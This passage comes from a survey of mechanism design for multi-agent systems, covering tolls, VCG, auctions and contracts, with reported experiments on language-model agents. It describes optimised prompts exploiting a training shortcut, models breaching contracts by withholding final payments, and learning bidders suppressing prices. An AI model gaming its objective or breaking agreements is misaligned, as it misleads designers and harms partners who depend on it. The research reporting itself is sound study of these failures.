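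Malenfant built a game with this structure for language models. Each of two agents has a case with several options whose values it can see. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can either answer a question about its own case or make a query, which reveals the other agent's unsafe option but lowers the querying agent's reward by 0.10. It can then post a warning before both make their final choices. An agent earns 0.35 for a correct local answer, 0.15 for the right final choice and 0.50 if both final choices are right. If an agent can choose correctly only after a warning, the payoffs are as follows.

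| | Partner queries | Partner answers locally |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Answer locally | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

Greed is −0.05 and fear is 0.45, so this is a stag hunt in which querying is the better choice only if the partner queries with probability above 0.9. A fee between 0.15 and 0.30 would turn it into a prisoner's dilemma.

To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner's behavior and varied the agent's share of a team bonus of 1. Querying reduces the agent's other rewards by 0.45, including the local reward it gives up, so it raises the agent's total payoff only if its share is above 45%. Across different query fees, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra each began querying at a share within 1 to 3 percentage points of the predicted one, on average. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where this lowered its own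 payoff, and Opus in 46%, although both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. A designer therefore can't assume that a language model will act on the reward it is given.

Malenfant then tried several ways to improve the teams:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate scripted examples of querying, warning and choosing. It raised team success, the share of episodes in which both final choices were right, from 1% to 65% for SmolLM3-3B. Qwen3-0.6B learned to query but rarely passed on useful information, and its team success stayed below 1%.
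- RLOO is a policy-gradient method that rewarded the target actions. After fine-tuning and then RLOO, OLMo-7B's team success rose from 1% to 39%.
- GEPA leaves the model unchanged and has it rewrite its own prompt after reviewing scored attempts. It raised Muse Spark 1.1's team success from 22% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%.

In training, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so Muse's new prompts had agents choose the second highest. Success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on value in this way, and to 0% when it was always the lowest-valued option. The objective favoured this shortcut because agents that choose correctly without querying earn 1.00 each, while agents that query earn 0.55.

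CREDIT, Malenfant's own method, works much like a difference reward. It makes copies of each episode that look identical but have different unsafe options, and replays each copy with and without the query. The query gets credit equal to its smallest gain across the copies, so a shortcut that works in only some copies can't replace the query. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus queried and succeeded in every test episode, whichever option was unsafe. Three smaller models succeeded in only 26% to 42% of the original episodes, largely because they didn't reliably pass on or use the information. CREDIT also kept Opus querying when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one. Opus earned 0.55 in that case, but could have earned 1.00 by choosing the highest-valued option without a query.

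Malenfant also tested GEPA and CREDIT in eight other games, and in four of these the methods optimised a social objective as well as private reward. The scores they optimised differed from the welfare measured afterwards, and team success and welfare did not always rise and fall together. In the trust game, agents decide whether to invest in each other and whether to reciprocate. In the common-pool game, they share a limited resource. These are OLMo-7B's results with the social objective.

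| Game | Method | Team success | Intended behaviour | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | None | 78.4% | 42.2% | 95.8% |
| Trust game | GEPA | 46.4% | 100% | 60.1% |
| Trust game | CREDIT | 39.1% | 92.7% | 55.2% |
| Common-pool game | None | 99.7% | 1.8% | 85.2% |
| Common-pool game | GEPA | 93.5% | 24.2% | 89.0% |
| Common-pool game | CREDIT | 58.6% | 29.4% | 80.8% |

In the common-pool game, GEPA lowered team success but raised welfare. In the trust game, both methods taught Qwen3-4B the intended behaviour perfectly and its team success stayed at about 46%, but welfare fell from 93.5% to 60.1%. Each figure averages only three runs, and CREDIT's results in the common-pool game varied widely. The trust game's fall in welfare is firmer evidence because it occurred in both models and with both methods.

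## Charging agents for the harm they cause and getting truthful reports

A designer who can't rewrite the agents' rewards may still be able to charge them. A Pigouvian charge makes an agent pay for the harm its action does to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the other agent's payoff by 3. With a charge of 3 on defection, a lone defector gets 4 − 3 = 1 and two defectors get −2 each. Switching from defection to cooperation now raises an agent's payoff by 2 whatever its partner does, the same amount by which it raises welfare. The charge therefore gives the agent the same incentive as a difference reward, without its developer having to change anything.

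Any charge above 1 would make cooperation dominant here, but to set a charge below the harm of 3 safely, the designer has to know how much each agent gains by defecting. If some agents gain 2, a charge of 1.5 won't stop them, although each of their defections lowers welfare by 1. If an agent with urgent work gains 5, its defection raises welfare by 2, and a charge of 3 still lets it go ahead. A charge equal to the harm gives the right result in all these cases, even if the designer doesn't know the agents' gains.

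When both agents cooperate, neither agent pays. A subsidy of 3 for cooperating would create the same incentive but cost the designer 6 every round. Both schemes need a reliable record of who defected and a currency that counts toward the agents' rewards.

### Tolls when each driver is negligible

The harm one more driver causes on a road depends on how many others are there. Let *c*(*x*) be each driver's travel time when there are *x* drivers, so their total time is *x* × *c*(*x*). As traffic increases, this total rises at a rate of *c*(*x*) + *x* × *c*′(*x*), where *c*′(*x*) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The first term is the new driver's own travel time and the second is the delay they cause the others, so the marginal-cost toll is *x* × *c*′(*x*).

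This toll makes every equilibrium optimal when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic:

1. With the toll, using a road costs a driver *c*(*x*) + *x* × *c*′(*x*).
2. At equilibrium, all the routes that drivers use between two places have the same cost, and no unused route is cheaper.
3. This cost is also the rate at which total travel time rises with traffic on the route, so moving a few drivers elsewhere can't lower the total.
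4. If each road's total time rises ever more steeply with traffic, or at least no less steeply, larger rearrangements can't lower it either.

The toll on Pigou's narrow road is worth *x*/1000 minutes, the delay worked out earlier, so drivers stop joining that road when there are 500 on each, which is the best split.

The toll is harder to get right if the designer has to fix it before knowing how many drivers there will be. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, consider a designer who expects only a quarter of the actual traffic. A designer who expects 250 drivers would set the toll on the narrow road at a quarter of a minute. If 1,000 turn up, 750 of them take the narrow road and the total travel time is 812.5 driver-minutes, compared with the optimum of 750. A fixed toll of half a minute would have been optimal for any number of drivers. They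 prove that tolls with this property exist on every network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of traffic raised to some power, with the same power for every road, though some of the tolls may have to be negative.

Drivers benefit from the toll only if they get the money back. On the narrow road, half a minute of travel plus a toll worth half a minute costs as much as the minute everyone spent before. The whole saving of 250 minutes goes to whoever collects the toll. Returning an equal share to all 1,000 drivers lowers each driver's cost to 0.75 minutes without affecting their choice of road. If the charge is pure waste, such as an artificial delay, it may achieve nothing. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a proof that, when tolls count as a cost, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement on any network with affine travel times.

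### Why the same toll can be worse than none

When each driver noticeably affects traffic, the corresponding toll on a road with *x* drivers is (*x* − 1) × (*c*(*x*) − *c*(*x* − 1)), the delay that one driver causes the other *x* − 1. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) found that this toll makes the price of anarchy worse. The table's first column gives the highest power of traffic in the travel-time formula.

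| Highest power | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed toll | Best toll that varies with traffic | Toll that uses data on the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (affine) | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.101 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.551 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.452 | 52 |

Two drivers are enough to show the problem. Suppose the travel time on every road equals its number of users. Driver 1 can take road A, or a detour over road B and two roads that nobody else uses. Driver 2 can take road B, or a detour over road A and two roads of its own. If both take the direct road, each has a travel time of 1, for a total of 2. If both take their detours, each has a travel time of 3, for a total of 6.

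Without a toll, the detours are not an equilibrium, because driver 1 could lower its cost from 3 to 2 by switching to road A and sharing it with driver 2. With the toll, driver 1 would also pay 1 for delaying driver 2, so switching would cost 3 and bring no gain. The detours therefore become an equilibrium, and the cost of the worst equilibrium rises from 2 to 6, as in the two-driver example of Paccagnan and colleagues.

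The toll makes a selfish driver act to minimise everyone's total travel time, so drivers can get stuck in a bad equilibrium, like the fully altruistic agents described earlier, whose worst ratio was also 3. The best outcome is still an equilibrium, but worse ones can also exist. However, Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows.

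The tolls they propose instead minimise the price of anarchy directly. For each power of traffic, a linear program (a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently) finds the toll for each number of users that gives the lowest worst-case ratio. A road's toll combines these tolls according to the road's travel-time formula. For example, if a road with *x* users takes *ax*² + *bx* + *c* minutes, the best fixed toll is 3*a*. These tolls don't depend on the rest of the network, so the designer doesn't have to recalculate them when a road opens or drivers change destination. In the two-driver example, even a small fixed toll on every road removes the bad equilibrium, because the detour uses three roads and the direct route only one.

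A designer with data on the whole network can do slightly better. In *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, Paccagnan and Gairing (2021) construct taxes that reach the ratios 2, 5, 15 and 52. They prove that no efficient algorithm, even one that dictates every driver's route, can guarantee lower ratios unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These ratios also hold for no-regret learners. The guarantee is much better where congestion matters little. For example, the ratio is 1.1 if travel times are affine and the part that depends on traffic is at most a tenth of a lone driver's time on each road.

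The worst equilibria may also be easy to leave. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that reaches the worst ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome. For example, each of the two drivers on detours has a cost of 3 whether it stays or switches to the direct road. If one switches, the other gains by switching too. Learners that occasionally experiment might therefore escape these equilibria, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

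### When only the agents know what they stand to lose

These tolls rely on travel times, which a designer can measure. But often only the agents know how much an outcome is worth to them, and they may lie. Suppose one computing slot is available and agents A, B and C value it at 10, 7 and 3. If the designer gives it free to whoever reports the highest value, all three will exaggerate. If the winner pays its own bid, A will bid less than 10 to keep some of the gain.

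A mechanism is incentive compatible if agents do best by reporting truthfully. In the strongest version, strategy-proofness, this is true whatever the others report. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, achieves it by charging each agent for the harm that its presence causes:

1. Every agent reports how much it values each possible allocation.
2. The designer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.
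3. For each agent, the designer works out the highest total that the others could have had without it, and subtracts what the others get in the chosen allocation. The agent pays the difference.

In the example, A gets the slot. Without A, B would have got it and the others would have received 7 instead of 0, so A pays 7. B and C pay nothing because their presence changes nothing for anyone else. A's payoff is 10 − 7 = 3, which is also how much its presence raises the total.

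An agent can't gain by lying. Its payoff is its own true value for the chosen allocation, plus the others' reported values for it, minus the total the others could have had without the agent. Its report can't change the last term, so it wants the allocation that maximises the sum of the first two terms, and the designer chooses that allocation if the agent tells the truth. If A reported 8, it would still win and pay 7, but if it reported 6, it would lose the slot and miss out on a gain of 3. B could win by reporting 11, but would then pay 10 for a slot worth 7 to it. With a single item, VCG is the same as a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

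*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that VCG is also individually rational, meaning that a truthful agent never ends up with a loss.

### What VCG cannot do

VCG generally doesn't balance its budget. If the three agents shared A's payment of 7 equally, B could gain by reporting 9 instead of 7, which would raise A's payment to 9 and B's share from 2.33 to 3. A refund that depends only on the other agents' reports avoids this incentive to misreport. For example, each agent could receive a third of the lower of the other two reports. A and B would then get 1 each and C would get 2.33, which returns 4.33 of the 7. No refund rule can always return everything while keeping truthful reporting dominant and the allocation efficient.

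Strategy-proofness also protects only against lies by one agent at a time. If B agrees to report 3, A pays 3 instead of 7, and they can split the 4 saved. Collusion can also change who wins. Suppose there are two slots. Agent X values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing, while Y and Z value one slot each at 3. Truthful reports give both slots to X. But if Y and Z each report 10, they win, and neither pays anything, because removing either one would leave the others' best reported total unchanged at 10. Welfare falls from 10 to 6. A single developer could do the same by registering two agents.

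Agents may also have too many values to report. An agent that may want any combination of *m* items has to report 2^*m* values, which is over a million for 20 items. Finding the best allocation can also take too long, and using an approximately optimal one can undermine truthfulness, because the argument above assumes that the designer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value.

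VCG can also require a subsidy when the agents own what they trade. Suppose a seller values its slot at 7 and a buyer values it at 10. By the same rule, the buyer pays 7, but the seller receives 10, because the buyer would have had nothing without the seller. The designer has to add 3, which is the entire gain from the trade.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism avoids this difficulty. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value. The values come independently from continuous distributions whose ranges overlap, so either party may turn out to value the item more. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

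- Trade takes place whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, and only then.
- Truthful reporting is an equilibrium.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to add money.

The loss can be moderate. If each party's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best mechanism without a subsidy lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's, and it captures 84% of the possible gains. The theorem doesn't apply if the designer is willing to pay the subsidy or knows in advance who values the item more.

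Payments make VCG's truthfulness possible. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under which no reasonable non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more alternatives is strategy-proof in general. The theorem covers rules that use only agents' rankings, where agents may rank the alternatives in any order.

### When bidders learn instead of reasoning

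Designers often give up on truthful reports and run a simple auction for each item, such as a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The item doesn't always go to the bidder that values it most. A bidder that usually has low values faces stiffer competition than its rivals do, so it bids closer to its value and sometimes beats a rival that values the item more.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) bounds this loss with a smoothness argument like the earlier one for congestion games. Let *p* be the winning bid for the slot that A values at 10.

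1. If A had bid 5, it would either have won and gained 5, or have lost because another bid was at least 5. In both cases, its payoff would have been at least 5 − *p*.
2. At equilibrium, A's actual payoff is at least this high, and no other bidder makes a loss.
3. Adding the seller's revenue *p* gives a welfare of at least 5, half the best possible.

Replacing the bid of 5 with a suitable random bid improves the guarantee to 63% of the best welfare, a price of anarchy of 1.58. In an all-pay auction, where losers pay their bids too, A can bid a random amount between 0 and 10. It then pays 5 on average, and if the highest rival bid is *h*, it wins with probability at least (10 − *h*)/10. Its expected payoff is at least 5 − *h*, and revenue is at least *h*, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. This bound counts payments as income for someone, so it doesn't cover agents that compete by using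 up computing power, which is a real loss.

Both arguments compare an agent's payoff with what it would have earned from a fixed bidding rule, so they also hold on average for no-regret learners. Roughgarden and colleagues extend the bounds to many simultaneous auctions, provided that no item is valuable only in combination with another. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e² Efficient* (2022) proves that a first-price auction for a single item, with independent values, achieves at least 86% of the best welfare at equilibrium. This is the exact worst case, and it is better than the earlier bounds guarantee.

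An agent's value for a slot may change from one job to the next. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, prove that the smoothness bounds still hold when each agent's private value is a new independent draw in every round. Each agent must have no regret for each value it might have, so bidding well only for valuable jobs isn't enough. An agent needs to see only its own payoff after each round and doesn't need to know how the others' values are distributed.

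These bounds apply to welfare, which includes the seller's revenue, so they don't prevent bidders from keeping prices low. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), the average bid of Q-learning bidders fell to 0.24 in first-price auctions for an item worth 1 to each of them, but this did not happen in second-price auctions. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023), the result depends on all bidders using the same specific Q-learning algorithms, and telling bidders the winning bid after each auction makes first-price auctions more competitive.

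*Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) points out that no-regret bidders in a first-price auction can pay well below the second-highest value, and that the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins. But it proves that if two bidders use algorithms that avoid actions with a poor average record, and their bidding settles down, the one with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other's value.

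*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) identifies a broader class of safe learners. A domination-avoiding agent almost never chooses an action if another action would have done better in nearly every past round. Multiplicative weights belongs to this class, but Q-learning does not, because it can accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. In any game, domination-avoiding agents learn to avoid strictly dominated actions, and then any actions that become dominated once those are gone. When two such agents compete as sellers in a standard market model, their prices approach the competitive level.

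The theorem implies that these agents learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but learn to cooperate if defection carries a charge above 1. With the charge, the designer doesn't have to rely on the agents working out the equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that agents learn to bid truthfully in a second-price auction, because many untruthful bids give the same result as the truthful one in most rounds and so are not strictly dominated.

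Language models don't always find the truthful bid either. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from 0 to 49. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, in which the price rises in small steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the previous bidder left, so both formats have the same allocation and payment rules.

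| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bids | Average bid minus value, ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock makes the right choice easier to see because, while the price is below an agent's value, staying for one more step can't hurt the agent, and an agent that leaves is certain to get nothing. If a designer has to keep sealed bids, the prompt can set out the possible payoffs, which roughly halved the errors. Prompting the models to form beliefs about their opponents made play worse overall. The models' stated plans were a poor guide to their bids, since the plans showed no more understanding of the auction when a prompt improved the bidding. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already bid close to their true values, which leaves little for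 a better format to correct. Truthfulness still varies between models, as *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* found in a sealed-bid VCG auction. A designer should therefore test the models that will take part by assigning them values and comparing their bids with those values.

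## Letting agents pay each other under binding contracts

A charge needs an authority to set and collect it. Agents can also agree on payments among themselves, so the designer doesn't have to work out how much harm each action does. In this research, a contract is a schedule of payments between agents that depends on their actions, is accepted by the agents, and is enforced. Suppose both agents in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, their payments cancel out.

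| Under the contract | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now the dominant action, because it gives 3 against a cooperator, compared with 2.5 for defecting, and 1.5 against a defector, compared with 1. Any payment above 1 has this effect, because greed and fear both equal 1 in this game. Both agents would sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. Neither agent then defects, so neither has to pay. Christoffersen and colleagues also use a payment of 1.5 to introduce contracts, but their prisoner's dilemma has different payoffs.

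The same contract also works in the stag hunt. An agent that cooperates with a defector would get 1.5 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 it could get by defecting, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. No-regret learners also respond to such contracts, because they stop choosing strictly dominated actions. They make some payments while they are still trying those actions, but *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that the average cost per round of this learning phase goes to zero.

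### Why gifts are not enough

Without a contract, an agent could still compensate its partner afterwards, but it would have no reason to. A defector that has exploited a cooperator has 4, and giving away 1.5 would leave it with 2.5. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that, in games played once, an action combined with a gift always gives the agent less than the same action without the gift, whatever the others do. At equilibrium nobody gives anything, and the stable outcomes (without randomisation) are the same as in the original game. A contract differs because the agents commit to the payments before they act.

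Gifts can still influence which equilibrium learners reach. Wang and colleagues trained agents in stag hunts where two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 2, 6 or 10. Agents that could send gifts during training learned to hunt together more often, which Wang and colleagues attribute to gifts making hunting less risky early on. Christoffersen and colleagues saw no such benefit in a milder stag hunt where the lone hunter gets 0. Gifts may also have more effect in repeated games, because an agent can decide whether to cooperate based on whether it received one.

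### How agents propose and accept a contract

Christoffersen and colleagues add contracts to Markov games, which are played over many steps. At each step, the current state and everyone's actions determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. One agent may propose a contract.

1. The proposer offers a contract, which lists a transfer between the agents for every combination of state and actions. It can also include a single payment on signing. Transfers always add up to zero across the agents.
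2. Every agent accepts or rejects the contract, and one rejection is enough to cancel it.
3. If all accept, they make the signing payment and play the game with the transfers added to their rewards. Otherwise they play the original game.

A contract changes what agents earn but not which actions they can take, so they cannot break it. In the game Cleanup, for example, an agent that wants to eat apples could offer to pay another for each piece of waste it removes. In some earlier research, agents committed to actions without payment. A selfish agent would never agree to clean on those terms, because cleaning itself earns nothing.

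### Why the equilibria maximise welfare

In their main theorem, Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every point the game could reach. A Nash equilibrium without this property may not maximise welfare. In Cleanup, for example, an agent might plan never to clean, even for good pay, and the proposer might therefore never make an offer. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither could gain by changing its plan alone, but it is not subgame-perfect because the agent would want to clean once a contract offering good pay was in force.

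The proof compares the highest possible welfare with what each agent would get if any agent rejected the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total welfare is 6, and each agent would get 1 after a rejection.

1. An agent accepts a contract only if it gets at least as much as it would after a rejection. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible welfare minus the other agents' fallback rewards, which is 6 − 1 = 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.
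2. Some contract gives the proposer exactly this much. It specifies a set of policies that maximises welfare, and it fines any agent that departs from them more than that agent could gain. The signing payment then takes everything the other agents would have above their fallback. In the prisoner's dilemma, both cooperate and earn 3, and the other agent pays the proposer 2 for signing, so they end up with 5 and 1.
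3. A contract that leads to lower welfare can't give the proposer as much, because there is less to share and the others still need their fallback rewards.
4. The other agents are indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so they might reject. The proposer could then leave them slightly more, and they would accept. But half of that extra amount would also have been enough, and so would a quarter, so the proposer would have no best offer. Since every agent plays a best response at an equilibrium, the others must accept the original offer.

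The theorem requires strong assumptions. The contract's enforcer must see the state and every agent's action, or at least be able to tell from the next state who deviated from the agreed policies. Enforcement must be certain, and agents must be able to pay fines as large as the most they could gain by deviating.

The right to propose contracts must stay with one agent. Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agent 1 can propose only if, in every round so far, it has cooperated and agent 2 has defected. After any other outcome, agent 2 becomes the proposer and can take the whole gain. Agent 1 therefore prefers a contract under which it keeps cooperating, agent 2 keeps defecting, and agent 2 compensates it. With the payoffs used here, welfare would be 4 in every round instead of 6.

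### Who keeps the gain

The proposer's contract raises welfare by 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the proposer keeps the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers to make the outcome fairer, but warn that this may lower welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, allowing only the first contract above, under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5, would leave each agent with 3 and would not lower welfare.

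Very unequal contracts can also fail when agents are still learning. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a proposer that offers two workers of different skill a share of whatever they collect. Working has a small cost. In the Coin Game, where the workers pick up coins on a grid, total welfare was 44.6 without a proposer and 3.4 with one that maximised only its own reward. According to Tłuczek and colleagues, a worker whose pay barely covers its costs has little reason to explore and improve.

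Penalising the proposer for differences in wealth raised welfare to 45.5, but a fixed rule that gave the workers two thirds of what they collected achieved the same welfare with only slightly more inequality. In a more complex trading game, the best of three penalty settings produced much higher welfare than the fixed rule (306 against 181), while the other two produced less. A designer should therefore try a simple fixed share before training a proposer.

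### Training agents to use contracts

A contract that can specify any transfer in any situation is too complicated to learn, so in their experiments Christoffersen and colleagues fixed the form of the contract and let the proposer choose a single number.

| Environment | What the proposer sets |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma for several agents | A payment from each defector to the others |
| Public goods game | A payment for each unit that an agent fails to invest |
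| Harvest | A payment for picking an apple with fewer than four others nearby |
| Cleanup | A reward for each piece of waste removed, which the other agents fund |
| Emergency Merge | A payment from an ambulance to each car, based on how far behind it the car stays |

In the public goods game, each agent can invest up to 1 unit. Investments grow by 20%, and the agents share the result equally. With *n* agents, an agent that invests 1 gets back only 1.2/*n* from its investment, so investing is worthwhile only if the contract makes the agent pay more than 1 − 1.2/*n* for not investing. This threshold is 0.4 with two agents, 0.7 with four and 0.85 with eight.

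Training the agents' play and contracting together with standard reinforcement learning worked well in the simple games, but less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The proposer can't tell how good a contract is until the agents have learned to respond to it, so it may reject good contracts early on. MOCA, a two-phase method from Christoffersen and colleagues, avoids this problem. In the first phase, the agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each. In the second, their play is fixed, and they learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

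With contracts, groups of two, four and eight agents learned to cooperate fully in the prisoner's dilemma, while separate training and gifts left them at mutual defection. In Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, welfare under MOCA was about equal to or higher than under a joint controller in every case except two-agent Harvest, where there was little conflict to resolve. In the public goods game, standard training with contracts did better than MOCA, perhaps because investing everything is so easy to learn that early estimates of a contract's value are reliable.

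These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they may seem. The researchers already knew which behaviour caused each dilemma and designed the contracts around it, so the agents only had to find a suitable price. In the second phase of MOCA, a contract also needed the agreement of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, that is much easier to get than the unanimous agreement the theorem assumes.

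### Contracts that language models write

Language models can negotiate in words, so the designer doesn't have to choose the form of the contract in advance. Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts and mediators were the most effective of their four mechanisms for capable models. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts on a small board of red and blue tiles. To enter a tile, a player must pay a chip of the same colour, and each player starts with chips that are almost all one colour. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but they can also break these promises.

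Wyse and colleagues let six older models negotiate which tiles to cover for each other, and had a program carry out the agreement. This raised the players' total reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Agreements in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game, were less useful. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with a contract carried out by the program, 61% without a contract and 46% with an ordinary-language one. Most contracts covered too few tiles, so the players still needed to trade. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer trades, and often said the contract made more trading unnecessary.

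The form of the contract also affected who gained. On some boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. When contracts transferred points, 39% of these boards ended with a contract that paid only one player. Contracts about tiles were more balanced, raising the weaker player's reward by 68% and making no clear difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player had the better bargaining position but failed to use it.

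Without enforcement, models often break their contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models as the customer or the supplier in an 11-week supply contract. The other side was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. The share of games in which the model broke the contract ranged from 16% (Gemini 3.6 Flash as supplier) to 90% (GPT-5.6-Sol as customer). GPT typically waited until it had received all the goods and then withheld the last payment. Breaches were no less common when contracts were easier to fulfil. Telling the models not to defect first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3% and 13% but also reduced their earnings.

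The models also included no clauses for things that could go wrong, such as a delivery shortfall, unless the prompt suggested it. In one environment where prices and losses varied a lot, only three of the nine model pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. When prompted, the models added such clauses, but this hardly made the contracts easier to fulfil.

### When a contract cannot tell situations apart

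Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover some circumstances that matter. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that incompleteness limits all mechanisms, so self-interested agents may fall short of the best outcome no matter what rules the designer writes.

A cell is a group of possible states of the world that the mechanism can't distinguish, so its rules have to be the same in all of them. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in every state it contains. For example, suppose a full lake holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5. The fishers can take 33 tons in the first case and 60 in the second and still have a full lake the next month. If their contract can't refer to the growth rate, it has to set the same limit for both cases. A limit of 33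 tons wastes fish when growth is fast, and a limit of 60 depletes the lake when growth is slow.

Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the best possible welfare minus the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium under the mechanism, averaged over the states. Their theorem says that this gap is positive for every mechanism with a property they call strict incontractibility. A mechanism has this property if, with some positive probability, the state is one in which no welfare-maximising outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

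1. In those states, even the best equilibrium has less than the highest possible welfare.
2. In all other states, an equilibrium can at most equal it.
3. The average gap is therefore positive. It is at least the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest amount that a suboptimal outcome can lose.

The property already assumes that in some states self-interested agents can't sustain the best outcome, which is most of the theorem's conclusion. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how common those states are and how much welfare the agents lose in them.

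An incontractible cell doesn't necessarily cause a loss. For example, the agent described earlier should defect in the prisoner's dilemma only when it has urgent work. If the contract can't refer to urgency, the cell is incontractible. But a contract that makes a defector pay a cooperator 3 still leads to the best outcome whether or not the agent has urgent work, just as a charge of 3 does.

Huang and colleagues give two conditions that do guarantee the property when defection is dominant:

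- The available evidence is the same whether a certain agent cooperates or defects. The contract must then treat both actions alike, so the agent still gains by defecting.
- The largest possible penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would be true if the agents couldn't pay more than 0.8.

Both conditions are plausible, for instance when effort is hard to observe or an agent has little to lose, but they are not inevitable. The designer can sometimes remove them by improving monitoring or requiring a deposit. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* originally said that "no realistic mechanism" could eliminate the loss, but the conference version has "no common mechanism".

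### Tests with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues created an incontractible situation for language models by adding hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate or defect and whether to make a high or low effort, but the contract can depend only on the first choice. With their formula and the payoffs used here, a contract that forces both agents to cooperate leaves them with the following game.

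| Both must cooperate | Other makes high effort | Other makes low effort |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2.67, 2.67 | 2.17, 3.00 |
| Low effort | 3.00, 2.17 | 2.00, 2.00 |

Welfare is highest, at 5.33, when both agents work hard, but each could then gain by slacking. If one slacks, the other does better by working hard. So if neither agent randomises, the stable outcomes have one agent working hard and the other slacking, with a welfare of 5.17. Without the contract, both agents would defect and welfare would be 1.33. The incomplete contract can therefore recover about 96% of the welfare that would be lost without it here.

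Huang and colleagues tested five models on 30 scenarios with various payoffs. Two copies of a model negotiated for up to five turns. In the enforced condition, another model turned their agreement into code that could change an agent's choice between cooperating and defecting, fine the agent, or transfer payoffs between the two. The table shows how often both agents cooperated with high effort, the only outcome that maximises welfare.

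| Prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort | Selfish instructions | No such instructions | Prosocial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
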